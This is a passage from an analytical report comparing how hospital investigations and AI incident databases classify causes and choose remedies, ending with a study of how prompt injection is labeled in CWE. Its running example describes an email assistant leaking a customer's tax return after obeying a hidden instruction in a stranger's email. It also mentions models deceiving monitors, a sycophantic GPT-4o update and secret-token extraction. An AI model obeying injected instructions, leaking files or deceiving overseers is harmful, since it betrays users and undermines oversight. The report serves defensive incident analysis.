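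None of the three treated the monitor's design as a cause. The accident authority found 17 incident reports about heart monitoring in the same unit from 2006 to 2012, and noted that the full instruction manual was 366 pages long. But the manufacturer had found no fault in the equipment, so the investigators concluded that it had worked as intended. If the reporting form had included a category for equipment that is easy to misuse, someone might have proposed a monitor that won't start until a nurse has entered whether the patient has a pacemaker.

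### Ranking the remedies

A monitor like that would have what safety engineers call a forcing function, a design feature that stops a person from continuing until they have done the right thing. Google's change to how its programs write web pages works similarly, because a programmer who uses the unsafe method gets an error. The US Department of Veterans Affairs classes forcing functions as strong remedies in its "action hierarchy", which ranks remedies by how much they depend on people changing their behavior.

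*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a remedy at each level of strength from Australian hospitals. A strong remedy was to change the electronic medical record so that only a sufficiently senior doctor could authorize changes to the criteria for calling an emergency team. A medium one was to review how staff ran their safety meetings. A weak one was to have a department share what it had learned.

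*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) applied the hierarchy to 4,579 recommendations from ten studies of hospital investigations. The table shows all the strong types of recommendation and some of the medium ones.

| Strength | Type of remedy | Number | Share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Standardize equipment or a process | 66 | 1.4% |
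| Strong | Change the building or physical layout | 60 | 1.3% |
| Strong | Involve leaders in a tangible way | 44 | 1.0% |
| Strong | Buy new devices after testing how people use them | 23 | 0.5% |
| Strong | Add a forcing function | 16 | 0.3% |
| Strong | Simplify a process | 14 | 0.3% |
| Medium | Adjust or improve a policy or guideline | 306 | 6.7% |
| Medium | Add a checklist or memory aid | 90 | 2.0% |
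| Medium | Change software | 69 | 1.5% |
| Medium | Add staff or reduce workload | 17 | 0.4% |

The 223 strong remedies make up 4.9% of the total. Lea and colleagues also give 6.8%, which excludes recommendations that didn't fit the hierarchy. By either count, fewer than one recommendation in 200 was a forcing function.

The hierarchy ranks a remedy by type, so a badly designed device could count as strong and a very good checklist only as medium. It also relies more on engineering experience and expert judgment than on measured results in hospitals, so "strong" means that experts expect a remedy to work and to last. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, note that no trial had tested whether root cause analysis or the remedies it produces are effective.

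### What hospitals chose

In a hospital root cause analysis, a team of staff reconstructs a serious event, identifies what contributed to it and proposes changes. Kellogg and colleagues studied all 302 analyses that a large US teaching hospital had reported to New York State between 2001 and 2008. A typical team had six to eight members, met once or twice and had to finish within 30 to 60 days.

Teams proposed solutions in only 106 of the 302 cases. The most common type was training, at 20%, followed by changes to a process at 19.6% and reminders of an existing policy at 15.2%. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 731 solutions and its main text as 499. The lower figure is probably right, because it matches the reported average of 4.7 solutions per case.)

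In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The investigating team concluded that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was effective as written and that human error had been a factor. It proposed emphasizing the policy again at staff meetings. This weak remedy followed naturally from the finding, but a team that wanted to avoid changing the policy would also have had good reason to describe the cause that way.

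Surgeons continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analyzed each case. Kellogg and colleagues blame poor remedies. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the reminders.

Each team also had to give its case one of four final labels. Cases labeled "standard of care met, no action needed" had no proposed solutions, but this isn't evidence that categories influence responses, because the label includes the decision to do nothing. Two other labels attributed substandard care either to systems or to an individual practitioner. It would be much more informative to know whether cases with those two labels received different remedies.

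### Better methods, weak remedies

If the method decides the remedy, investigators who look for causes in the wider system should propose stronger fixes. Bowditch and colleagues examined 300 investigations of very serious incidents at 56 Australian health services in 2022 and 2023. In almost all the reports, the investigators said they had used a systems approach. Yet 47% of the cause labels concerned the people involved, and only 19% concerned the organization. Of the remedies, 6% were strong, 51% medium and 43% weak.

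Bowditch and colleagues conclude that the focus on people led to weaker remedies. Their totals are compatible with that, but they counted causes and remedies separately and leave to future research which ones occur together. The investigations that blamed individuals may not be the ones that proposed training. And a hospital with no money for new equipment might prefer both to blame individuals and to choose a cheap remedy, in which case neither would have led to the other.

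The investigators' claims about their approach may also mean little. They used AcciMap, a method that arranges causes in levels, from the people and equipment at the scene up to government, in only four of the 300 cases. Root cause analysis was the most common method, at 39%.

A scheme with fixed categories could make investigators consider every level, but only if they can apply it consistently. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which comes from aviation, sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them more likely, supervision, and organizational influences. Each level divides into narrower categories. For *Our first review*, a study of root cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals, a team tried HFACS on some of the reports but rejected it because the reports described some root causes too vaguely to classify.

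Even with good records, analysts may agree less as categories become narrower. When two of the Australian researchers independently classified 40 of the incidents under a World Health Organization scheme, their kappa was 0.95 for the broad type of incident and 0.82 for the more specific process that went wrong. Both figures are high, and with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The researchers did not report a kappa for the harder judgments behind the 47% and 6% figures, which were the level of each cause and the strength of each remedy. A single researcher made both judgments for each report, and the group discussed unclear cases every week.

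A more direct test of a method would be to have investigators analyze the same accident with HFACS, AcciMap and STAMP (which treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits), then compare the recommendations. Each method would need its own team, because people who had already analyzed the accident would carry over what they had learned. The teams should also have the same powers and budget, or the test would repeat the main problem with the Swedish case.

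In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) studied England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which used the kind of method the Australian researchers recommend. The branch was independent of the hospitals, had professional investigators and drew on AcciMap. Of 39 recommendations in its reports from 2021 and 2022, 36 were weak, three were intermediate and none was strong.

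The researchers also held focus groups with 12 investigators from the successor body and interviewed 11 senior people at organizations that receive its recommendations. The investigators said they consulted those organizations early to make the recommendations easier to carry out. Sometimes they softened a recommendation because the recipient had called it unachievable. The recipients complained that recommendations came without a business case or an estimate of the problem's scale. The successor body can't force anyone to act on its recommendations, and one interviewee said that some "ended up in the bin".

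This is fairly strong evidence that looking for causes throughout the system is not enough to produce strong remedies, but it doesn't show that the method made things worse. Peerally and colleagues acknowledge that a national body may reasonably recommend a policy and expect hospitals to turn it into something stronger, although their interviews suggest that this is difficult. The Australian hospitals were writing recommendations for themselves, so the lack of strong remedies in England doesn't show that its investigators did worse.

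### A trial with three versions of one accident

*Accident Report Interpretation* (2018) comes closer to isolating the effect of how someone describes an accident. Researchers at Griffith University in Australia wrote three versions of a report on the same real accident and gave one at random to each of 93 employees of three construction companies, including engineers, construction managers and safety advisors. They then asked each person for three recommendations. Because the assignment was random, differences in experience or opinion should have roughly balanced out across the three groups.

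The first version was the company's own report with identifying details removed. It told a linear story that focused on human error. For the second, a researcher wrote a short summary and listed strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats for five parts of the job, such as the tools and the daily briefing. The third version gave each person's account word for word and listed the difficulties they had faced as contributing factors. Two people then sorted the recommendations without knowing which version had prompted them.

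| Version | Recommendations aimed at the people involved | Recommendations to punish someone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear story of human error | 27.55% | 4 |
| Analysis of five parts of the job | 8% | 0 |
| Several people's accounts | 5.15% | 0 |

The difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance, although the statistical test somewhat overstates this because it treats each recommendation as independent, and most participants wrote three. The form of the report influenced what people recommended but did not determine it, since readers of the first version still aimed more than 70% of their recommendations at the system.

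The second and third versions also included background information that the first lacked, and readers may have responded to that rather than to the structure. The researchers reply that the style of a report determines which facts go into it. That is a reasonable defense if a company is deciding whether to change its reporting form, because a new form would change the facts too. But the trial can't show how a category affects readers when the facts stay the same. The researchers cite an experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky that comes closer to testing this. People who read about crime in a fictional city were more likely to propose enforcement if the text called crime a "beast", and social reform if it called crime a "virus".

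Remedies classed as "aimed at the system" were not necessarily strong. They included telling people about the accident, revising documents and reinforcing work practices, and the hospital hierarchy would rank much of this as weak or medium. The participants also didn't have to work within a budget or persuade a manager. The trial therefore shows that the form of a report can affect which remedies people first think of. The Swedish and English interviews suggest that many such ideas are dropped in the discussions that follow.

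### How far this applies to AI incidents

Accident investigators usually know more about an event than someone who labels an AI incident from news articles. In the Swedish case, staff told the accident authority that they had noticed no alarms, but the manufacturer's files showed that someone had silenced four alarms from the control center. An analyst without those files would probably have recorded that the monitor made no sound, and might have proposed a louder monitor. Labels based on press reports may therefore influence repairs less than investigators' findings do, perhaps rightly.

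The role of regulators is harder to compare. New York required hospitals to analyze certain events, and the Swedish regulator could judge whether a hospital had done enough. The English investigators had no such power, and neither do the people who run public databases of AI incidents. Outside analysts don't pay for the remedy, so they have less reason than a hospital team to stop at causes that are cheap to fix, but a company can more easily ignore their conclusions.

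The action hierarchy also needs care when applied to AI. One reason to rank staff training low is that people forget and leave. A retrained model doesn't forget in that way, and a company can give every customer the new version at once. But retraining still only makes a mistake less likely, whereas the contacts-only rule in the email example is close to a forcing function.

Investigators may also need time to develop suitable methods for AI. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008), published by the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, estimated that investigation methods typically lag 20 years or more behind changes in technology and society.

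## AI incident taxonomies: what they record and how consistently

Most public records of AI incidents begin with a news article. Before labelers categorize an event, they have to decide whether it belongs in the record, which requires judging what caused it.

### Which events count

In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) to exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They give the example of a company whose AI program exposed employee data because of conventional access controls, not any AI component.

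The tax return leak passes this test because the assistant sent the file. Suppose a stranger had instead downloaded the tax return because the company left the customer's file store open to anyone with the web address. The permission fault would be at least as bad, but the event would not be an AI incident. That limit is reasonable for a database about AI, but it means that every access failure in the database involves an AI system. A reader could therefore easily overestimate how often the model was the problem.

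Editors accept an event as a near harm if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't. If the contacts-only rule had stopped the assistant from sending the tax return, editors would probably treat the rule as a built-in safeguard and leave the case out. They would also have nothing to record if a retrained model had ignored the hidden line. The database therefore contains failures of both kinds of defense but very few successes, so nobody can use it to tell which kind succeeds more often.

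Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applies a similar test. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements: an entity, a harm or potential harm to it, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behavior. It excludes a 2017 incident in which a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. It includes a 2018 incident in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, because the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians.

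These requirements remove a fair number of cases. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 59 of the 82 incidents that CSET reviewed in the information and communication sector meet its definition of AI harm.

AIAAIC, a repository of AI and algorithmic "incidents and controversies", uses another definition, under which incidents can include potential harm but must have become public. Hoffmann and Frase observe that AIAAIC and the AIID both show a steep rise in incidents, but their totals differ substantially, probably because they define and collect incidents differently.

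### What each scheme records

The AIID's own entry for an incident names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. Editors add a description of about 500 characters and can attach responses, such as a correction or a fine. No field covers the technical cause or what the system had permission to do. The closest is a tag, "AI agent systems", for systems that carry out consequential steps using tools, permissions or delegated authority. Atherton and McGregor also suggest viewing cases in terms of misuse, failure or security, and their security category includes attacks on an unsafe permission structure. These categories can overlap, and the tax return leak arguably fits all three.

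CSET's taxonomy for the AIID contains far more detail about harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. For intangible harm, Hoffmann and Frase chose to track detrimental content, discrimination and violations of rights, and did not give privacy its own category. If the leaked tax return caused no financial loss, an annotator might record it only as a possible violation of rights. The taxonomy also records how closely a person was overseeing the system. Oversight is related to permissions but distinct from them, since an assistant that asks for confirmation before sending may still have access to every file.

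The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme is more useful to an engineer. Besides the technical cause, an annotator records the system's purpose and the technology behind it. For the email case, someone working from a newspaper article could mark both a model failure and an access failure as "potential" instead of "known". This label records the annotator's uncertainty, but anyone who later counts causes has to decide how to treat the potential ones.

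MIT's domain taxonomy is no more useful for choosing a repair than its causal taxonomy. It sorts incidents into seven broad domains with 24 subdomains. Two of the most common domains in the AIID are "Malicious Actors" and "AI System Safety, Failures, & Limitations". The tax return leak could go in either, and neither label would help the company decide whether to retrain the model or narrow its permissions.

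The OECD has a reporting framework and a news monitor. As Sidhu and colleagues describe the framework, the person filing a report states whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, can choose categories such as overreliance or human error, and can describe failures at the level of the data, the model or the system. Someone at the company could use it to report both the model's mistake and the missing permission check. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a language model to fill in fields such as harm type, severity and country from news articles. If the articles about an event disagree on whether it is an incident or only a hazard, the monitor uses the most common classification.

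*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a framework for systems that take actions, such as the email assistant. The framework divides the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are the fixed parts of the agent, including its training, so they cover much of what engineers would call the model. Excessive access to tools is a contextual factor. The table applies these categories to the email case and lists the repair that each finding would suggest.

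| Factor | Group | What an investigator might find | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning methods | System | Training did not teach the model to treat text in emails as less authoritative than the customer's request | Retraining (model-level) |
| Scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its inputs and tools | System | The code passed a stranger's email to the model without screening it | An input filter (model-level) |
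| Tools | Contextual | The assistant could open every file and write to any address, though it only had to summarize mail | Narrower permissions (architectural) |
| Information | Contextual | The email contained a hidden instruction | Keeping strangers' mail away from the assistant (architectural) |
| Misunderstanding | Cognitive error | The model took the stranger's text for the customer's instruction | None in particular |

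Because the framework has a place for each of these findings, an investigator has less reason to stop at the first one. Ezell and colleagues likewise argue that, for prompt injection, different categories point to corrective actions that different people can take. They also admit that the line between system and context can blur. A count of "system factors" would be a poor guide to spending because it would combine faults in training with faults in ordinary code.

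The next table compares the schemes by what they have a place for.

| Scheme | Harm | Cause | Failing component | Permissions held | Repair made | Could it separate a model fault from a system fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID's own fields | Yes | Only in the description | Names the product or type of system | No | Yes, as an attached response | No |
| CSET | Yes, in detail | Only whether the AI's behavior is linked to the harm | No | No, only human oversight | No | No |
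| Goals, Methods, and Failures | No | Yes, known or potential | Names the technology | No | No | Sometimes |
| MIT causal | No | Who, intent and timing | No | No | No | No |
| MIT domain | Type of risk | No | No | No | No | No |
| OECD reporting framework | Yes | Yes | Data, model or system | Autonomy only | Unclear | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Yes | Mostly in summaries | Mostly in summaries | No | Mostly in summaries | Rarely |
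| Ezell and colleagues | Starts from a harm or hazard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though it points to possible repairs | Yes |

Only two schemes could reliably make the distinction, and both depend on information from inside the company. The schemes that outsiders have applied to hundreds of incidents mostly can't make it, so an engineer who looks up past cases is much more likely to learn who was harmed than what access the system had.

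### What the law requires companies to report

Companies know more than journalists do, so mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, depending on how each law defines an incident.

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, which excludes near misses. California's SB 53 also requires harm in most cases. For example, unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) is reportable as such only if it results in death or injury. However, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

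The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

| Law | Near misses | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Excluded | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Applies in stages; in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
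| California SB 53 | Only certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, as the governor announced on signing it in December 2025 | Applies from 2027 |

Under the American laws, the only near misses a developer may have to report concern how its model behaves. For example, a developer may have to file a report if it discovers its model deceiving its monitors, but not if it discovers that its assistant could have sent any customer's files to anyone, unless that flaw leads to a harm the law covers. Regulators who rely on these reports will therefore learn about some model faults before they cause harm, but about few permission faults.

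Outsiders may learn little from the reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU rules send reports to different authorities and don't require anyone to combine or publish them. The Californian and New York laws don't require public disclosure either, and they apply to only a few developers.

The EU's requirements on causes are also loose. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template has companies first answer "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", then give the definitive root cause in a final report. The third draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice called for companies to report the chain of events and carry out a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues criticized the EU for not describing how to do the analysis or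 what information to use. In the tax return case, a company could answer the Commission's questions by writing that the model had followed a malicious instruction. That answer would be true, but it would let the company stop at the cause it already knew how to fix, as many of the Swedish accident investigators did.

### Why public reports seldom give the technical cause

In instructions published on the AIID's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, CSET tells its annotators that they probably won't have enough information to complete the field for the AI's tools and methods, and that they should enter "unclear" in that case. Hoffmann and Frase explain that developers rarely publish information about how they built their systems, so the reports often lack technical details.

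For AI agents, the missing material includes the model's written reasoning and its browser history. Ezell and colleagues say these records would help explain how a prompt injection succeeded, but the records can contain sensitive information and public databases usually don't have them. In the email case, the assistant may have recognized the stranger's instruction as suspicious and obeyed anyway, or it may never have distinguished the instruction from the customer's request. The logs could show which happened, but a newspaper report would be the same in both cases.

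Sometimes even the developer can't be sure what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's tentative explanation that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. But when xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in unrelated conversations the following month, xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The public record probably contains more causes like Grok's, because a company can identify and reverse a single change fairly easily.

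Legal risk is another obstacle to documenting incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that companies avoid documenting AI harms because people who sue them could obtain the documents. He founded the AIID hoping that companies and governments would share their own incident data, but after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. A detailed account of what went wrong would help people suing a company as well as engineers trying to prevent a repeat.

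McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. If that works, a company could fix its permissions after a leak without outsiders seeing a cause label or any sign that the incident prompted the fix.

He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because companies and officials already have routines for sharing security flaws and the politics are easier. On that view, the same email leak may produce a better technical record if the company files it as a security flaw rather than as a harm. The initial label can therefore also affect repairs by influencing how much anyone writes down about the cause.

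Causes are also missing from the database because editors are rightly cautious. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to omit technical claims that the sources don't establish, and they warn researchers not to treat an incident title as a finding about technical causes. An editor who guessed "missing authorization" from a news story might well be right, but later readers could mistake the guess for evidence.

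### How far people agree

CSET had two annotators classify each incident independently. The AIID published their labels separately, under headings such as CSETv1_Annotator-1 and CSETv1_Annotator-3, but without an agreement figure. A researcher could calculate one by comparing the labels for each incident, but it might overstate the original agreement because CSET's staff reviewed each other's annotations before publication and could have removed some disagreements.

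The best available figures on how consistently people apply a range of AI incident taxonomies come from a small pilot in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the AIID's reports on 10 incidents and classified them under five schemes. They rated the severity of each incident for ten types of harm, and their agreement on these ratings was 0.31, only "fair" on the scale MIT used. Their agreement on the level of risk under the EU AI Act was 0.56, or "moderate".

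MIT used a version of kappa for ordered ratings that weights a three-step disagreement nine times as heavily as a one-step disagreement, so the kappa of 0.31 reflects more than reviewers choosing neighboring numbers. But the estimate is rough because all 100 severity ratings came from the same 10 incidents. MIT attributes the disagreement to differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports, and categories that require judgment.

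Mengesha and colleagues obtained somewhat better agreement on a narrower task, in which raters decided whether AIID entries matched a precise question, such as whether a self-driving vehicle had caused injury or property damage. Average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.56 for the vehicle question and 0.68 for one about chatbots and self-harm, so people disagreed fairly often even on yes-or-no judgments about harm. Judging from the same articles whether the model or the surrounding system was at fault would presumably be harder.

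Researchers with access to companies' internal records report much higher agreement, even on causes and repairs. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used records that included on-call engineers' discussions. Its annotators reached a kappa of 0.93 for root cause and 0.89 for mitigation. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 incidents into four types of cause, such as infrastructure failures and errors in model configuration. A second labeling of 31 of the incidents gave a kappa of 0.89.

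Both figures probably overstate how consistently people label incidents. The first team labeled its incidents in several rounds and kept the best result, and the second used only four categories. The incidents were also failures of a running service, which engineers already know how to diagnose. Still, the contrast with the MIT pilot suggests that much of the disagreement over public incidents comes from poor information, so better records might help more than a clearer taxonomy.

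### A perfect score on 20 incidents

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, reports perfect agreement on a taxonomy meant to guide repairs. The taxonomy's six classes correspond to layers of an AI product, so a company can send each failure to the team responsible for that layer. For instance, an infrastructure failure calls for more capacity, while an integration failure calls for guardrails and output checks. Bajaj argues that a taxonomy that can't drive remediation has "no operational value," even if its labels are correct.

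To test the classes, Bajaj gave an outside engineer the six definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents, without examples or Bajaj's own labels. The engineer chose the same class as Bajaj for all 20, a kappa of 1.00.

Twenty matches don't rule out a fair amount of disagreement. Suppose that the two would disagree on 14% of such incidents in the long run. The chance of 20 matches in a row would be

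0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, then, the result is compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from zero to about 14%.

There was also only one rater, who Bajaj discloses had written a related paper on failures in AI agents. A rater who already thinks about failures much as Bajaj does may fill gaps in the definitions with the same assumptions, as CERT/CC found with the designers of its own method. The sample also covered only five of the six classes. Bajaj had no real public incidents for the sixth, operational failures, and had represented it with composites of anonymized company cases.

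The two raters also agreed on labels that another analyst could reasonably reject. In two cases a model had made up legal advice or citations. Both raters labeled these cases "Safety & Compliance", classifying them by their consequence, legal liability, rather than by their mechanism, fabrication. Classifying by consequence is discouraged in CWE's guidance and was the most common error in the audit by Nong and colleagues.

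Here, though, the consequence label may lead to the better repair. Bajaj treats the cases as failures to check citations before anyone relied on them. That suggests adding a verification step, whereas labeling the cases as model errors would suggest improving the model. Bajaj points out that a model that invents only one citation in a thousand will still cause legal errors if nobody checks. The same reasoning applies to the email assistant, where a label that omits the model's mistake can still point to a more reliable defense.

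### Letting language models choose the labels

The AIID's collection is growing faster than people can classify it, so researchers have turned to language models. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker. A model first summarizes the reports on an incident, identifies the harms, and assigns labels from MIT's two taxonomies. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each harm. It receives only structured information about the harms for this rating, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to errors. The tool also stores a short justification for every choice so that people can trace mistakes.

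Early spot-checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The June 2026 pilot tested this more formally. The two human reviewers discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating, and MIT compared the labels from eight language models with those agreed labels.

With the original instructions, several models matched or exceeded the agreement between the two people on severity, cause and domain. The models did much worse on the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With these clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five schemes.

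MIT concludes that automated labels have accuracy comparable to the human baseline, but there are reasons for caution. The baseline for severity was only 0.31, so a model could match it and still be unreliable. MIT also tested the new instructions on the 10 incidents it had used to write them, though it plans to hold some incidents back in future. The comparison also somewhat favors the models, because each person's labels were compared with another individual's, while the models' labels were compared with a consensus, from which discussion had presumably removed some individual mistakes.

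Every model did well at labeling cause, but those labels came from MIT's causal taxonomy, which wouldn't help anyone choose a repair. The tracker's June 2025 update (AI Incident Tracker, 2025) also added a diagram of potential causes for each incident, which could be more useful to an engineer, but the pilot did not test those diagrams. If a news article doesn't mention what the assistant had permission to open, even a good language model's answer will be a guess.

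Mengesha and colleagues likewise found that a language model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. For the question about self-driving vehicles, average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person, higher than between two people. But the model did worse on whether the event itself was of the right kind, where its agreement with people was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. None of these differences is very reliable, because each question had only three or four raters.

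Another approach is to have several models vote. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* used three language models to independently sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories, mostly security risks, or mark them as out of scope. The researchers reasonably treat unanimous labels as more reliable, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. The researchers also warn that their measurements are weaker for harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, for which they relied on 342 AIAAIC incidents whose descriptions read like journalism.

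An organization's response to an incident may be easier to label than the cause, and so easier to study from public records, because companies often announce what they did. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) reports 93% reliability among three coders who sorted reparative actions in a sample of 200 AIAAIC incidents. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, matched the coders' labels 87% of the time.

### From labels to counts

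Counts of entries can mislead even when every entry is labeled correctly, because one entry may cover far more harm than another. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each describing one suicide. The 12 entries they found for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few summarized wider problems, including an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. From 2024 to 2025, the number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold.

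Counts also rise when more people use a product. US regulators recorded 537 relevant incidents involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage figures are rough and partly extrapolated from Waymo's announcements. But a manager who saw only the incident counts could conclude that the vehicles' safety measures were failing when they were probably improving.

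Few AI products have usage figures comparable to vehicle mileage. For the email assistant, the equivalent would be the number of messages from strangers that it read while it had access to private files, which only the company could supply. Without that figure, a rise in "prompt injection" incidents might reflect weaker models, wider permissions or more customers, and each would call for a different response.

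### One taxonomy or several

The AIID hosts several taxonomies and leaves responsibility for each one with its contributors. The database's founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues defend this variety and argue that taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. They think countries do need to reconcile their legal definitions, since a definition determines who has to report.

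A single scheme would also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Maintainers could keep revising the scheme, but then older and newer counts would not be comparable. McGregor adds that security specialists and people who work on other kinds of safety have different methods and priorities, and that forcing one group's approach on the other slows adoption.

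Hoffmann and Frase warn that if two databases define harm differently, analysts may reach different recommendations without being able to tell whether the incidents or the definitions are responsible. They propose a shared core, the four elements of AI harm, and each organization can add its own categories. If organizations document their changes, analysts can see which parts of the data they can safely combine.

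Mengesha and colleagues suggest standardizing the question and leaving the categories open. An analyst specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. Two analysts with different taxonomies could then answer the same question from the same records. This works well for tracking harm, but analysts can't use it to recover a cause that nobody recorded.

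Their interviews with 42 AI risk and safety professionals also suggest who would use the results. People in financial services said that trends in their own sector would strengthen the case for security reviews and investment in governance. But those working on technical threat models or safety testing were among the least likely to find the method directly practical, because their priorities depended on model capabilities and deployment schedules. Incident categories may therefore have more influence on budgets than on the engineers who design defenses. However, the interviewees were describing what they expected to do, and the researchers did not track any actual repairs.

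The two positions are easier to reconcile if the shared record contains facts instead of labels. For an AI agent, it could list what the agent had read, which tools and files it could use, what it did, and what the company changed afterward. The company could find most of this in its logs, and analysts wouldn't need to agree on whether the model or the system was to blame before recording it. The privacy officer, the model researcher and the security engineer could each apply their own taxonomy to the same record, and someone could later check which labels came before which repairs.

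## A test case: how prompt injection is labeled and repaired

The researcher in the email example classified the tax return leak as prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison coined that term in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, and several classifications now include it. They list different remedies, so an engineer who looks up the same leak in two of them could find two different repairs.

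### CWE's entry for prompt injection

CWE added an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, in November 2024. MITRE named it *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (an LLM is a large language model), taking the word "neutralization" from older injection flaws such as command injection (CWE-77), which it sits below in the Research view. A program neutralizes input to a database by removing or converting the characters that the database would read as part of a command, but a language model has no fixed set of dangerous characters.

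| Mitigation listed under CWE-1427 | Effectiveness rating | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Remove misleading or dangerous characters from users' input, and identify that input as untrusted | High | Model-level |
| Build prompts so that the model can tell the developer's instructions from users' text | Moderate | Model-level |
| Train the model to disregard malicious input and not to leak secrets | None given | Model-level |
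| Have a separate component monitor the output | None given | Model-level |
| Fine-tune the model to control dangerous input | None given | Model-level |

All five are model-level defenses. The first could become an architectural defense if the system withheld permissions whenever the model read untrusted text, but the entry doesn't include that step.

The entry's worked examples do include architectural repairs, at least in the January 2026 version. In one, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and an attacker adds a request after one of the entry numbers. MITRE's repair accepts only "CWE-" followed by digits, a format in which an attacker can't express an instruction. But this repair works only when the input has a fixed format, so it wouldn't work for emails.

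In the other example, a joke-telling assistant has a secret token in its standing instructions, and a user gets it to reveal the token. MITRE first adds an instruction to refuse such requests and describes the risk as "significantly mitigated". It then suggests redesigning the program so that the instructions don't contain the token. The second repair is much better because the model never receives the token and so can't reveal it.

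The entry also may not cover the tax return leak at all. According to its mapping notes, another weakness, which they don't name, may be the root cause if a prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted. In the leak, that material was a stranger's email that the assistant read. This type of prompt injection is called indirect prompt injection.

MITRE updated the entry's examples in CWE 5.0, but the mitigations were the same in mid-November 2026, according to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center. A page with the same title in D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalog of defenses, linked no defensive technique to the weakness when last captured in September 2026. The D3FEND page was experimental, so probably nobody had made the links yet.

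### Other CWE labels for the same leak

MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* (CWE-1426) covers products that use a model's output without checking it properly. Its first mitigation is architectural and calls for running the model without privileges, because its output can't be trusted. The other three are model-level: training, output moderation, and tools that compare texts by meaning. The entry also warns that developers may rely on input filters and model alignment while "assuming they are more effective than they actually are".

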